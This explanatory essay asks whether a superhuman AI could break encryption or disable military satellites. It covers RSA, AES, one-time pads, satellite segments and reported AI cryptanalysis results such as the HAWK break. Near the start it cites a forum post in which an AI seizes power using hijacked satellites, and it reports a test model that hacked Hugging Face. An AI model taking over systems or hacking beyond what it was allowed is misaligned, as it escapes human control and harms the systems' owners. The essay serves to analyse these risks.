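# Could a superhuman AI break encryption or disable satellites, and would that change the military balance of power?

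## What encryption and satellites do for armed forces, and what the claim says

Armed forces use encryption to keep their orders, plans and intelligence secret. They use satellites to transmit much of this information, determine positions, photograph the ground and detect missile launches. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that an AI far better than people at mathematics and hacking could break the encryption, disable the satellites, or both, and that its owner would gain an advantage large enough to upset relations between nuclear-armed states.

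The claim comes in pieces, from different people. On encryption, AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), a guest commentary, gives AI "a real shot" at showing that every method by which strangers can agree on a secret over an open channel is breakable. Its author expects that intelligence agencies would keep such a discovery to themselves. On satellites, *AI takeover using space assets*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what an AI could do after compromising hundreds of them, and lists grounding aviation, crippling phone networks and disrupting military command. (In that post the AI seizes power for itself. The claim about the military balance puts a government in charge of it.)

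The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* allows that a superhuman AI might produce a "wonder weapon" able to override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns more broadly that AI could "rupture the balance of power". Hendrycks gave The Washington Times (2025) two examples, a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike and sensors able to find submarines, neither of which centres on breaking codes or disabling satellites.

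An AI is superhuman in a field when it clearly outperforms the best human experts. The fields that matter here are mathematics, hacking and military planning. Superintelligence is broader, and a petition quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The claim can start with a much less capable AI, such as one that is superhuman at breaking ciphers but mediocre at planning a war.

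Current AI systems have advanced considerably in both mathematics and hacking. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, which he had developed with the company's Claude model; two organisations certified it by computer a day later, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In July of that year, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to CBS News. Anthropic announced codebreaking results the same month, but they affected no deployed system, as PostQuantum's *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) notes.

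### From a weakness to a military advantage

It helps to set the claim out as a chain of steps:

1. An AI finds a weakness, such as a mathematical shortcut against a cipher or a mistake in the software of a satellite control station.
2. Someone uses the weakness against systems in actual service, and so reads their traffic, forges a command or takes control.
3. This access has a military effect. For example, a fleet loses its communications, or a general learns where the other side will attack.
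4. The effect changes what one state can force another to accept.

The claim depends on a series of steps, any of which can fail. There may be no shortcut for breaking the cipher. A shortcut may be useless against a network that uses a different cipher or has no connection to the outside world. Forces that lose a satellite may fall back on cables, radio and paper maps. And a state that has lost much of its surveillance and communications may still have nuclear weapons.

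Critics of the claim raise that last obstacle most often. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as a position of unrivalled dominance in which competitors are "greatly militarily outmatched". According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a technological lead becomes such an advantage only if its holder can overcome the strongest nuclear deterrent its rivals could build. Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) similarly explains that either Cold War superpower could expect to be destroyed in a second strike if it attacked the other. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy grants that nuclear weapons do not end coercion or even the risk of war, but says they limit what states can force on a nuclear-armed adversary.

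If each of the four steps had an even chance of success, given that the steps before it had succeeded, the whole chain would succeed one time in sixteen. This estimate can be too low, though, because there is often more than one way to complete a step. For example, an attacker who cannot calculate a key may be able to steal it. An AI good enough to find a new flaw is also probably good at using it, so access is more likely than not once the AI has found one.

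The likelihood of the final step is the hardest to estimate. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures and found nobody confident of predicting the outcome. They also observe that general-purpose technology and long-run economic growth have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. This counts somewhat against a claim that rests on one or two capabilities, but much less against the view that AI as a whole will shift the balance.

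### Encryption and digital signatures

Encryption turns a readable message into scrambled data that only someone with the right key can unscramble. The key is a number, usually written as a string of bits (zeros and ones). Designers assume the enemy knows the full method, so the message's secrecy has to depend entirely on the key.

In symmetric encryption, both parties share a secret key. The main example is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which cuts a message into 128-bit blocks and scrambles each block in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the length of the key. AES has been a standard since 2001, and *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, notes that the deployed version has so far withstood every serious attack, including extensive unpublished testing by the US National Security Agency. The drawback of symmetric encryption is that someone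 has to get the key to both parties first, which for most of history meant using a courier or a codebook.

Public-key encryption removes this need by letting strangers agree on a secret over an open channel. The first practical scheme available to the public was RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977. It works with numbers so small that one can follow it by hand:

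- Alice picks two prime numbers, 5 and 11. She publishes their product, 55, together with the number 3. This pair is her public key.
- Bob wants to send her the message 4. He cubes it to get 64, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, which is 9.
- Alice has a private key, 7. She raises 9 to the seventh power, divides by 55 and finds the remainder 4, which is Bob's message.

Alice calculated the 7 from her two primes, 5 and 11. The smallest positive number divisible by both 5 − 1 and 11 − 1 is 20, and 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. An eavesdropper who can split 55 into 5 and 11 can therefore find the 7 too. 55 is easy to split, but RSA in practice uses products of 617 decimal digits or more. Nobody has published a way to split a well-chosen number of that size on ordinary computers in a useful time, or proved that no such way exists. Elliptic-curve schemes and the newer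 ML-KEM serve the same purpose as RSA but use different mathematics.

A digital signature is a mathematical proof that a message or software update came from the holder of a given key. Alice can make one with the numbers she already has. To sign the message 4 she raises it to the seventh power, divides by 55 and attaches the remainder, 49. Anyone can cube 49, divide by 55 and get 4 back, which shows that the signer knew the 7. (Real systems add padding to the numbers and sign a short digest of the message, but the principle is the same.)

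A secure connection to a website combines these tools. The browser and the site exchange public values, and each uses them to compute the same secret, which an eavesdropper cannot compute. The site signs its part of the exchange, and the browser checks the signature so that no one else can pose as the site. Both sides then use the secret to make a symmetric key, typically for AES, and encrypt everything that follows with it, because symmetric encryption is much faster than public-key encryption.

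Because these jobs are separate, an attacker gains different things from different breaks. Someone who can undo the public-key exchange can read the conversation, including recordings of old ones, so an army's enemy would know its plans. Forging signatures reveals nothing in the recordings, but it lets an attacker pose as the site or pass off hostile software as a genuine update. An army's units may then obey orders that the enemy wrote.

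Armed forces use the same mathematics in their own equipment. Encrypted radios carry voice and data between units. Aircraft transponders answer coded challenges so that friendly air defences do not fire on them. US Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites broadcast an encrypted military signal, which is much harder to counterfeit than the civilian one. Many military networks still rely on symmetric keys that staff load into the equipment beforehand, and to that extent a break in public-key encryption would not affect them.

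### How much work a key demands

Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to break a cipher or signature scheme faster than by trying every key. The best known attack determines a scheme's security level, and a level of 128 bits means that attack needs about 2^128 steps.

The security level can differ from the length of the key. AES with a 128-bit key has a level of about 128 bits, since nobody knows an attack much better than trying every key. Public-key schemes need longer keys to reach the same level because they have more structure for an attacker to exploit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts both a 256-bit elliptic-curve key and a 3,072-bit RSA key at the 128-bit level.

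A 128-bit AES key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried 10^18 keys every second would need 3.4 × 10^20 seconds to try them all, which is about 10^13 years, or nearly 800 times the age of the universe. On average, it would find the key halfway through. A machine a million times faster would still need about ten million years to try every key. A 256-bit AES key multiplies the work by another 2^128.

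To get around this, a superhuman AI would need a method that avoids nearly all of the search, because running the search more cleverly on more computers would not be enough. At 10^18 steps a second, an attack that finishes in a day can take at most about 2^76 steps. Breaking a 128-bit cipher that fast would mean cutting the work by a factor of 2^52, or about 4.5 × 10^15. A discovery that cut it by a factor of a thousand would be a notable research result, but messages would still be as safe as before.

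### What satellites do, and where they fly

Communications satellites connect ships, aircraft and ground units that are out of range of ordinary radio, and carry the control link for drones piloted from another continent. Imaging satellites take images of the ground with cameras or with radar, which works at night and through cloud. Other satellites detect radio and radar signals.

Navigation satellites, such as GPS satellites, broadcast the time from atomic clocks. A receiver uses the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites to compute its position and the exact time. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so even a tiny timing error puts the computed position well off the true one. Guided bombs steer by these signals, and radio and telephone networks use them to stay synchronised, so losing GPS would affect many systems besides navigation.

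Missile-warning satellites carry infrared sensors that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and these sensors give a government most of the warning it will get.

The height of an orbit largely settles what a satellite can do and how many of them a service needs:

| Orbit | Height above the ground | Main military uses | Coverage |
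|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | Up to about 2,000 km | Imagery; newer communications networks | Each satellite passes overhead in minutes, so constant service takes dozens to thousands |
| Medium Earth orbit | About 20,200 km for GPS | Navigation and timing | About two dozen satellites cover the globe |
| Geostationary orbit | 35,786 km, over the equator | Communications; missile warning | Each satellite stays above one spot, and a handful cover everything except the polar regions |
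| Highly elliptical orbit | From a few hundred km to about 40,000 km | Communications and missile warning for the far north | Each satellite lingers for hours over high latitudes |

Losing one satellite badly disrupts a service that depends on a handful in geostationary orbit, but has little effect on a network of thousands in low orbit. The satellites in such a network tend to run the same software under the same controllers, however, so one flaw there might disable a great many at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

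A satellite system also has four segments. The space segment is the spacecraft, the ground segment is the control stations and their computer networks, the link segment is the radio traffic to and from the spacecraft, and the user segment is the customers' equipment, from dishes and modems to the GPS receiver in an artillery shell. Disrupting any of the four can end the service, so an attacker may be able to "disable a satellite" without touching it. OODA Loop, a trade publication on technology and security, singles out ground stations, which offer attackers several ways in, and radio links that run over open telecommunications channels.

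### Where encryption and satellites meet

A satellite carries out any command that passes its checks, including commands to turn, fire a thruster, shut down a transmitter or load new software. Operators of military satellites therefore encrypt and authenticate their commands. They commonly authenticate a command by attaching a short code computed from the command and a secret key that the satellite also holds. Someone who could forge that code, or who stole the key from a control station, might be able to command the satellite. Encryption is just as important for the orders and intelligence that satellites transmit. A satellite's beam can cover a whole region, and anyone inside it with a suitable dish can record the signal, so only encryption keeps the contents secret.

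Repairs take longer in orbit than on the ground. *AI takeover using space assets* argues that the space industry may adapt slowly to new kinds of hacking, because its hardware is remote, expensive, hard to make and long-lived, and because regulation is fragmented. Operators can often send new software to a satellite, but they cannot replace a chip that has an outdated cipher built into it.

Nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, links, people and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack and order a response, depends on both encryption and satellites. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) describes the American version as a "system of systems" with, by some estimates, more than 200 parts on the ground, in the air and in space. Together they give the president early warning, authentication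 and secure two-way communication. Having so many parts gives an intruder many places to look for a flaw, but it may also give commanders alternatives when one part fails.

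## Which kinds of encryption a new algorithm could break

Nobody has proved that public-key encryption is secure. It relies on problems that are easy to set and seem hard to solve. The main evidence that they are hard is that many capable people have failed to find a fast method. Symmetric encryption is also unproved, but there are reasons to expect it to withstand a mathematician much better than today's. The one-time pad, an old method, would withstand any mathematician.

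### RSA and the factoring problem

A standard textbook example of RSA uses slightly larger primes than 5 and 11:

- Alice picks the primes 61 and 53 and multiplies them to get 3233. She publishes 3233 together with the exponent 17.
- She multiplies 61 − 1 by 53 − 1 to get 3120. Her private exponent is 2753, because 17 × 2753 = 46,801, which is one more than 15 × 3120.
- Bob wants to send the message 65. He raises it to the 17th power, divides by 3233 and sends the remainder, 2790.
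- Alice raises 2790 to the power 2753, divides by 3233 and gets the remainder 65.

An eavesdropper, Eve, knows 3233, 17 and 2790. She tries dividing 3233 by each prime in turn, and the sixteenth, 53, goes in exactly 61 times. She can now calculate 3120 and then 2753 as Alice did, and read everything anyone sends to Alice. RSA is therefore secure only if factoring large numbers is hard and there is no way to read the messages without factoring, and nobody has proved either of these.

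Trial division is hopeless against a product of 617 digits, but there are better methods. One idea is to look for two square numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by the target. 57² is 3249, which leaves 16 when divided by 3233, and 16 is 4². So 3233 = 57² − 4² = (57 − 4) × (57 + 4) = 53 × 61. The best published method for ordinary computers, the general number field sieve, finds pairs of squares like this for enormous numbers by combining a huge collection of smaller relations. To factor a number n it takes roughly this many steps:

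exp[ (64/9)^(1/3) × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3) ]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the formula leaves out a correction that matters less as n grows. The number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits, but far more slowly than it would if the attacker tried every divisor. For a 617-digit (2,048-bit) number, the formula gives about 2^117 steps. Doubling an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the attacker's work by about a billion, while doubling an AES key from 128 to 256 bits multiplies it by 2^128.

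Could there be a much faster method? The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, wrote that there is "no theoretical reason" why factoring should be intractable. Confidence in RSA came from two decades of failure to find a good method, he observed, but the same two decades had greatly improved the methods available, and someone had recently broken the first key size proposed as safe. Thirty more years have passed without a published fast method for ordinary computers, which is better evidence than he had. (Peter Shor found a fast method for quantum computers in 1994.)

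### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Factoring is one of many problems whose answers are easy to check. Multiplying 61 by 53 confirms that they are factors of 3233, even if finding them was hard. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose answers can be checked quickly NP, and the class of problems that can be solved quickly P. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. No one knows whether P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

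Even if the answer to that question is "no", encryption also needs problems that are hard in nearly every case and whose answers are known to whoever sets them. Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that mathematicians cannot yet rule out. He illustrated them with a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss by setting him a problem he can't solve.

| World | What is true there | Can Grouse stump Gauss? | What encryption survives |
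|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or near enough | No, as Gauss can solve anything Grouse can check | One-time pads only |
| Heuristica | Hard cases exist, but finding them is itself hard | Only after long preparation | In practice, one-time pads only |
| Pessiland | Hard problems are easy to produce, but not together with their answers | Yes, but Grouse can't solve the problem either | One-time pads only |
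| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers cannot agree on a secret in public | Yes | Symmetric encryption, hashes and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret in public | Yes, and Grouse can share the answer with every other pupil in front of Gauss | All of these, plus public-key encryption |

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to undo. If P equals NP, no one-way functions exist (Kabanets and Andrews, 2011, *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*, lecture notes). Undoing a function means finding an input that produces a given output, and checking a guess takes only one run of the function, so the problem is in NP. A hash, which condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint, is meant to be one-way.

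According to the commentary in AI Frontiers, most experts believe we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania, not in any of the first three worlds. We seem to live in Cryptomania, because RSA, ML-KEM and other public-key schemes appear to work. But Impagliazzo assumed that the inhabitants of each world know every algorithm that exists there, and we do not. We might live in Minicrypt and be using public-key encryption only because nobody has found the algorithms that break it. An AI might discover which of the two worlds we live in, though it could not change that.

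Proving that we live in Minicrypt would be very difficult, because someone would have to break every possible way of agreeing on a secret in public, including ways nobody has invented. Impagliazzo could not see how to start. But breaking every scheme in use is a smaller task and would have much the same effect for some years.

### Communicating in Minicrypt

Digital signatures would still work in Minicrypt because they can be built from one-way functions alone. Suppose Alice wants to sign either "yes" or "no". She picks two long random numbers, one for each answer, and publishes the hash of each. To sign "yes", she reveals the first number, and anyone can hash it and compare. To forge a "no", someone would have to find a number that matches the second hash, which means inverting a one-way function. With 256 pairs of numbers, Alice can sign the 256-bit digest of any message. Each set of pairs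 can safely sign only one message, and the signature takes up 8 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for an elliptic-curve signature. Later designs let one short public key cover many signatures. Phones and computers could therefore still check software updates.

Civilians could no longer send a private message to someone they have never met without trusting an intermediary. AI Frontiers suggests that users of an app such as Signal would have to exchange keys in person, perhaps by scanning a code on each other's phones. For the web, a trusted intermediary would send a key to both the browser and the site, and each customer would get an initial key on a physical card, like a SIM card. The intermediary could read everything and impersonate anyone, and a government could order it to do so.

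An internet that used only symmetric encryption would be worse than today's, but there are precedents for it. Bruce Schneier (2018) points out in *Cryptography after the Aliens Land* that the Kerberos login system of the 1980s and the GSM mobile phone standard both worked without public-key encryption. He also suggests getting one piece of a key from each of five servers, so that no single server has the whole key.

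Armed forces would find it easier than civilians to rely on shared keys. An army knows who its members are, has couriers and secure depots, and already loads many keys by hand. IQIM, a quantum research institute at Caltech, notes that shared keys were all that any army had until the 1970s. But if the enemy captured a radio, every unit that shared its key would need a new one, and some might have to wait for a courier. Two allies who had not planned to fight together would have to exchange keys before they could talk securely. A thief or spy at the centre that issued the keys could expose the whole force's messages.

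Classified networks would also be affected. The US National Security Agency's current rules require ML-KEM, a public-key scheme, for setting up keys at every classification level, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. These networks would lose most of a protection called forward secrecy. Two computers can make a fresh public-key exchange for each conversation and then delete the secret, so someone who later steals a long-term key cannot open recordings of earlier conversations. Schneier expects symmetric substitutes to be weaker and much more complicated.

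### Why public-key schemes look more fragile

A symmetric cipher only has to scramble a message thoroughly in a way that the key can reverse. Public-key encryption is harder to design because anyone must be able to encrypt a message that only one person can decrypt. This requires a hidden relationship between the public and private keys, such as the one between 3233 and its two prime factors. Few mathematical structures provide such a relationship, and those that do also give an attacker something to exploit. AI Frontiers raises the possibility that any structure orderly enough to let strangers agree on a secret would also let an eavesdropper find it.

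The best example is SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum cryptography, the public-key schemes meant to resist quantum computers. In SIKE, two parties each took a secret path through a large network of elliptic curves and ended up with the same secret. For this to work, each had to publish where their path sent certain points. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used this information and a theorem from the 1990s to work out the secret path. The attack took about an hour on an ordinary PC. NIST had moved SIKE into a further round of evaluation only weeks before, and researchers had been studying the underlying idea for about a decade.

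The attack on SIKE shows that experts can be badly wrong about a public-key scheme for years. It also shows that the idea needed to break a scheme may already be in the published literature, where an AI that has read all of it might well find it. It doesn't show that every public-key scheme will be broken. Related schemes that do not publish the extra points survived the attack, and RSA has withstood ordinary computers for nearly fifty years. But age doesn't guarantee security. In August 2026, an attack on McEliece, which is about as old as RSA, reduced the work needed to find a key to below NIST's threshold, according to preliminary estimates.

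Encryption schemes also differ in how much structure they have. ML-KEM uses lattices, which are grids in many dimensions, with extra algebraic regularity that makes the keys smaller and the calculations faster than with less regular lattices. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as having less long-term confidence in regular lattices after its latest research, and more in irregular ones, although its attack is useless at real key sizes. This fits the argument that structure is a liability, but it is one result from one company.

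Symmetric ciphers are easier to strengthen. Schneier imagines aliens with enough mathematics to break all encryption. He thinks public-key schemes might be vulnerable to them, but finds it "unimaginable" that symmetric encryption would be, calling it "so much nonlinear muddle". By his rough estimate, adding one bit to a key makes encrypting less than one percent more work, while it doubles the work of trying every key. Designers can also add rounds. AES uses at most 14, and Schneier suggests imagining a version with 128 rounds and a 512-bit key.

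This is a designer's judgement, however, and nobody has proved it. Longer keys would not help against a flaw that let an attacker skip the search. The argument is also stronger for symmetric encryption in general than for AES in particular. There are many ways to scramble data, and it would be surprising if one method broke them all, but an attacker who wants to read today's traffic only has to break the cipher that protects it.

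### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is a kind of encryption with a proof of secrecy that holds however capable the attacker is. Its key is a string of random letters as long as the message, and it is used only once.

Suppose a commander wants to send HOLD, and the next four letters of the pad are QXVB. The commander numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each letter of the message to the matching letter of the pad, and subtracts 26 from any total above 25, which gives XLGE. The recipient has the same pad and subtracts it to get HOLD.

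An enemy who intercepts XLGE can try every pad. The pad QXVB gives HOLD, SDPA gives FIRE and BLYL gives WAIT. There are 26^4, or 456,976, possible pads, and for each four-letter message exactly one of them produces XLGE. Since the pad is random, all of them are equally likely, so the enemy learns only the message's length. Claude Shannon published the general proof in 1949. A superhuman AI could list all 456,976 messages instantly, but it could not tell from the intercepted letters which one the commander sent.

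A one-time pad does not stop tampering. An enemy who guesses that XLGE means HOLD can shift the letters so that it decrypts to FIRE. A short authentication code prevents this. It uses up more of the shared random key, but it can also be secure against any amount of computing.

One-time pads are hard to use at scale because someone has to make, deliver, guard and destroy as much key as there is traffic. This is manageable today for written orders, because a one-terabyte drive holds enough key for a billion messages of a thousand characters. A video feed of 5 megabits a second would use up the same drive in less than three weeks. If each of 1,000 units needed a private pad with every other, the force would need 499,500 pairs of pads. Reusing a pad is dangerous because an enemy can subtract one encrypted message from another and cancel the key. Soviet reuse of pads helped American codebreakers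 read Soviet messages in the Venona project. Schneier considers pads unusable outside specialised niches. Short orders to submarines or missile crews are a plausible niche, which matters a good deal to the question of the military balance.

### Three kinds of breakthrough

A proof that P equals NP would be the most dramatic mathematical advance against encryption and would put us in Algorithmica, but it might not break anything. It might show that fast algorithms for NP problems exist without supplying one, and an algorithm that counts as fast in the mathematical sense can still be too slow to use. If an algorithm's work grew as the hundredth power of the key length, attacking a 128-bit key would take 128^100, or 2^700, steps, far more than the 2^128 needed to try every key. Mallory Knodel (2026) also argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that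 the consequences would depend on how efficiently those problems could actually be solved. A proof that P does not equal NP would not guarantee that encryption is safe either, because factoring could still turn out to be easy.

A fast algorithm for a single problem, such as factoring, could do much more damage. If someone could factor a 2,048-bit number in 2,048^3 steps, or about 8.6 billion, a laptop could break an RSA key of that length in seconds or minutes, and moderately longer keys would not help. Elliptic-curve schemes depend on a different problem, so breaking them would require a separate algorithm. A factoring algorithm would not affect AES or the lattice schemes.

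The third possibility is a better attack on a single scheme. Its effect can range from negligible to a complete break, as happened with SIKE. The usual remedy is to switch to another scheme, but according to a NIST estimate cited by AI Frontiers, new algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to come into general use. If an AI broke schemes faster than engineers could replace them, public-key encryption might become unusable in practice, even though nobody had shown that a secure scheme is impossible.

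An army needs to know how many steps an attack takes at the key sizes in use. Outsiders don't know this for the most serious recent case. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld the methods, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

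### Reading messages and forging signatures

In RSA the same private exponent both decrypts and signs, so an attacker who factors 3233 can read Alice's messages and sign as Alice. Many systems use separate keys or schemes for encryption and signing, so a new algorithm might let an attacker read messages but not forge signatures, or the reverse.

An attacker who breaks encryption can read recorded messages without the target noticing, and no later repair can make those messages secret again. Forging signatures is more limited because it works only from the day the signature method is broken, and only against devices that still accept that method. The attacker also has to deliver the forgery, which gives the target a chance to notice.

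But a forger can do more, such as take over a whole machine with a false software update. An attacker who controls part of the network can pose as a headquarters and read what people send to it, even if the encryption itself is sound. A single forgery can also affect many targets. Certificate authorities vouch for websites' keys, and one authority's signing key "can affect millions of sites", a security executive told Reuters in CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*.

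Engineers have mostly worked on keeping data from being read before working on preventing forgery. Dawn.fi's *Yhdysvaltain turvallisuusviranomaiset varoittavat* (2026), a Finnish news report, says that 73 percent of browser connections to the internet company Cloudflare use post-quantum encryption, while the certificates that prove a site's identity still rely on older mathematics. Cloudflare considered the certificates less urgent until AI's progress in mathematics changed its view. They could wait when the only threat was a quantum computer, because nobody could forge them until one was built. A new algorithm that ran on ordinary computers would allow forgery as soon as it was discovered.

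The NSA warns that the signature check some devices run on their built-in software may be impossible to update after purchase, and it tells owners to plan to replace the hardware where necessary, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The advice covers weapons and military command systems, some of which stay in service for decades.

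## What AI systems have found in codebreaking so far

In mid-2025 language models could not break even the most basic ciphers, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). A year later, the company's Claude Mythos Preview had found new attacks on several weakened ciphers and on a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. These attacks exploited weaknesses in the mathematics, whereas the same model had earlier found programming mistakes in cryptographic software. Several laboratories produced more results in the autumn, and experts have checked some of them much more thoroughly than others.

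### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme built on lattices. In May 2026 NIST advanced it and eight other schemes to the third round of a competition for post-quantum signatures, according to The Hacker News (2026). It had come through two years of expert review.

In HAWK, the signer publishes a lattice that is a disguised copy of another, and the private key is the hidden transformation between the two. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a symmetry of the lattice could help an attacker find the key. A symmetry is a change that leaves the lattice looking the same, as a quarter turn does to a square grid. HAWK's lattice has some obvious symmetries that don't help, but with a suitable extra one, the attacker would only have to search a lattice with about half as many dimensions. The work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so this would roughly halve the exponent.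 Van Gent and Pulles said at the time that their work did not affect HAWK.

Mythos Preview found the missing symmetry. Several copies of the model worked together in an isolated computing environment, with mathematical software and access to published papers. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but a second pursued it, and after they exchanged messages both reported that it worked. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges for its models.

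The attack cut the expected work of finding a HAWK-256 key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. It ran in three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). But HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers provided as a target. The versions they proposed for use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, remain impractical to attack. Longer keys would have restored the lost security but removed HAWK's main attraction, its efficiency. The developers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day, as ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports.

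Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics. It applies well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. The break of SIKE also used ideas that had already been published.

### Ciphers with some of their rounds removed

AES-128 has ten rounds. When researchers can't break the whole cipher, they attack versions with fewer rounds, which shows how much of the designers' safety margin remains.

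An Anthropic researcher built software that let Mythos Preview propose and test attacks on AES. The first runs ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. The researcher then told the model to look for something new and set it to work on seven rounds. Over the next three days, the researcher sent it three more substantive prompts, none with technical content. One asked for "something that worth publishing". This result also cost about $100,000.

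The best earlier attack on seven rounds, from 2013, works from both ends of the cipher towards the middle. The attacker stores a huge table of partial results from one side, then computes from the other side and looks for a match. One stage required trying 256 values of an unknown quantity and looking up each one. Mythos Preview found a way to compute a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so one lookup replaces 256. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but other savings make up for this.

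The company also reported attacks on two other ciphers. One is LEA, an internationally standardised cipher for low-power devices.

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Best earlier attack | Mythos Preview's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2^105 chosen plaintexts | Also 2^105 chosen plaintexts, but 200 to 800 times faster, with about 2^89 operations |
| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 work | Under 2^30 plaintexts, and under an hour on a desktop computer |
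| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | Over 2^70 pairs of plaintexts and 2^90 decryptions | Practical recovery of the full key |

A chosen plaintext is a message that the attacker picks and gets the victim to encrypt. The attack needs 2^105 of them, all encrypted under the same key, before the attacker can start on the 2^89 operations. A device that encrypted a billion blocks a second would need about 10^15 years to encrypt that many. Green finds this result much less interesting than the one on HAWK, and he adds that even the speed-up is only theoretical because nobody can run the attack.

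The new AES attack reaches seven rounds, as the one from 2013 did, so the security margin is still three rounds. The progress on LEA is more impressive, because an attack that nobody could have carried out now takes a desktop computer less than an hour. However, full LEA has eleven more rounds than the version attacked, and each extra round usually makes an attack much harder, until the method stops working. Someone may later extend an idea from a reduced-round attack to the full cipher, but until then, messages encrypted with the full cipher are as safe as before. Anthropic was still working out how much data the LEA attack needs and why it works better on some keys than others.

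### CryptanalysisBench

To measure these abilities more systematically, Anthropic and academics at three universities built CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks drawn mainly from four NIST competitions. The first tier contains schemes that people have already broken in practice. The second contains schemes with no known practical break, at full strength and in scaled-down versions, and the third contains ciphers in real use. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reprints the benchmark's summary.

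The test covered five models, four from Anthropic and OpenAI and one, GLM-5.2, that anyone can download. Each broke between 65 and 86 percent of the schemes in the first tier. In the second tier, each broke 6 to 12 schemes at full strength and 24 to 61 of the scaled-down versions. The first-tier scores are the least informative, because the attacks on those schemes are public and may have been in the models' training data. The full-strength breaks are better evidence, though many competition entries have had far less scrutiny than AES. Two findings appear to be new: an attack that recovers keys from a scheme called SpoC, and an error in the published security proof of another, KINDI.

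AI has also found flaws in schemes built on sound mathematics. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) describes AI agents that searched published designs for mistakes while a researcher judged each candidate. Eight designs failed, including an electronic voting protocol, and the search found no attack on three others. Each failure came from how the designers had used a hard mathematical problem, and none of the attacks made the problem itself easier to solve.

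### RSA: bigger numbers and forged signatures

In September 2026 Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored RSA-896, a 270-digit number from an old public challenge. He used Claude and up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People,” Germany* (2026). Anyone who has the two factors can check the result by multiplying them, so it needs no expert review.

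The same month, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored a slightly smaller number, RSA-260, which has 260 digits (862 bits). Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that the calculation took about 4,900 days of graphics-chip time, spread over many chips, and cost about $414,000. AI coding agents helped to write and tune the software, and Lu estimates that the most expensive stage cost about a tenth as much as in earlier public work. The algorithm was still the general number field sieve, so the AI helped with the engineering but found no new mathematics.

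A tenfold saving makes little difference to the security of the keys in use. By the formula in the previous section, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion (2^35) times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. Scaled up from the price of factoring RSA-260, the cost would be nearly $40 quadrillion, some 300 times the world's yearly economic output.

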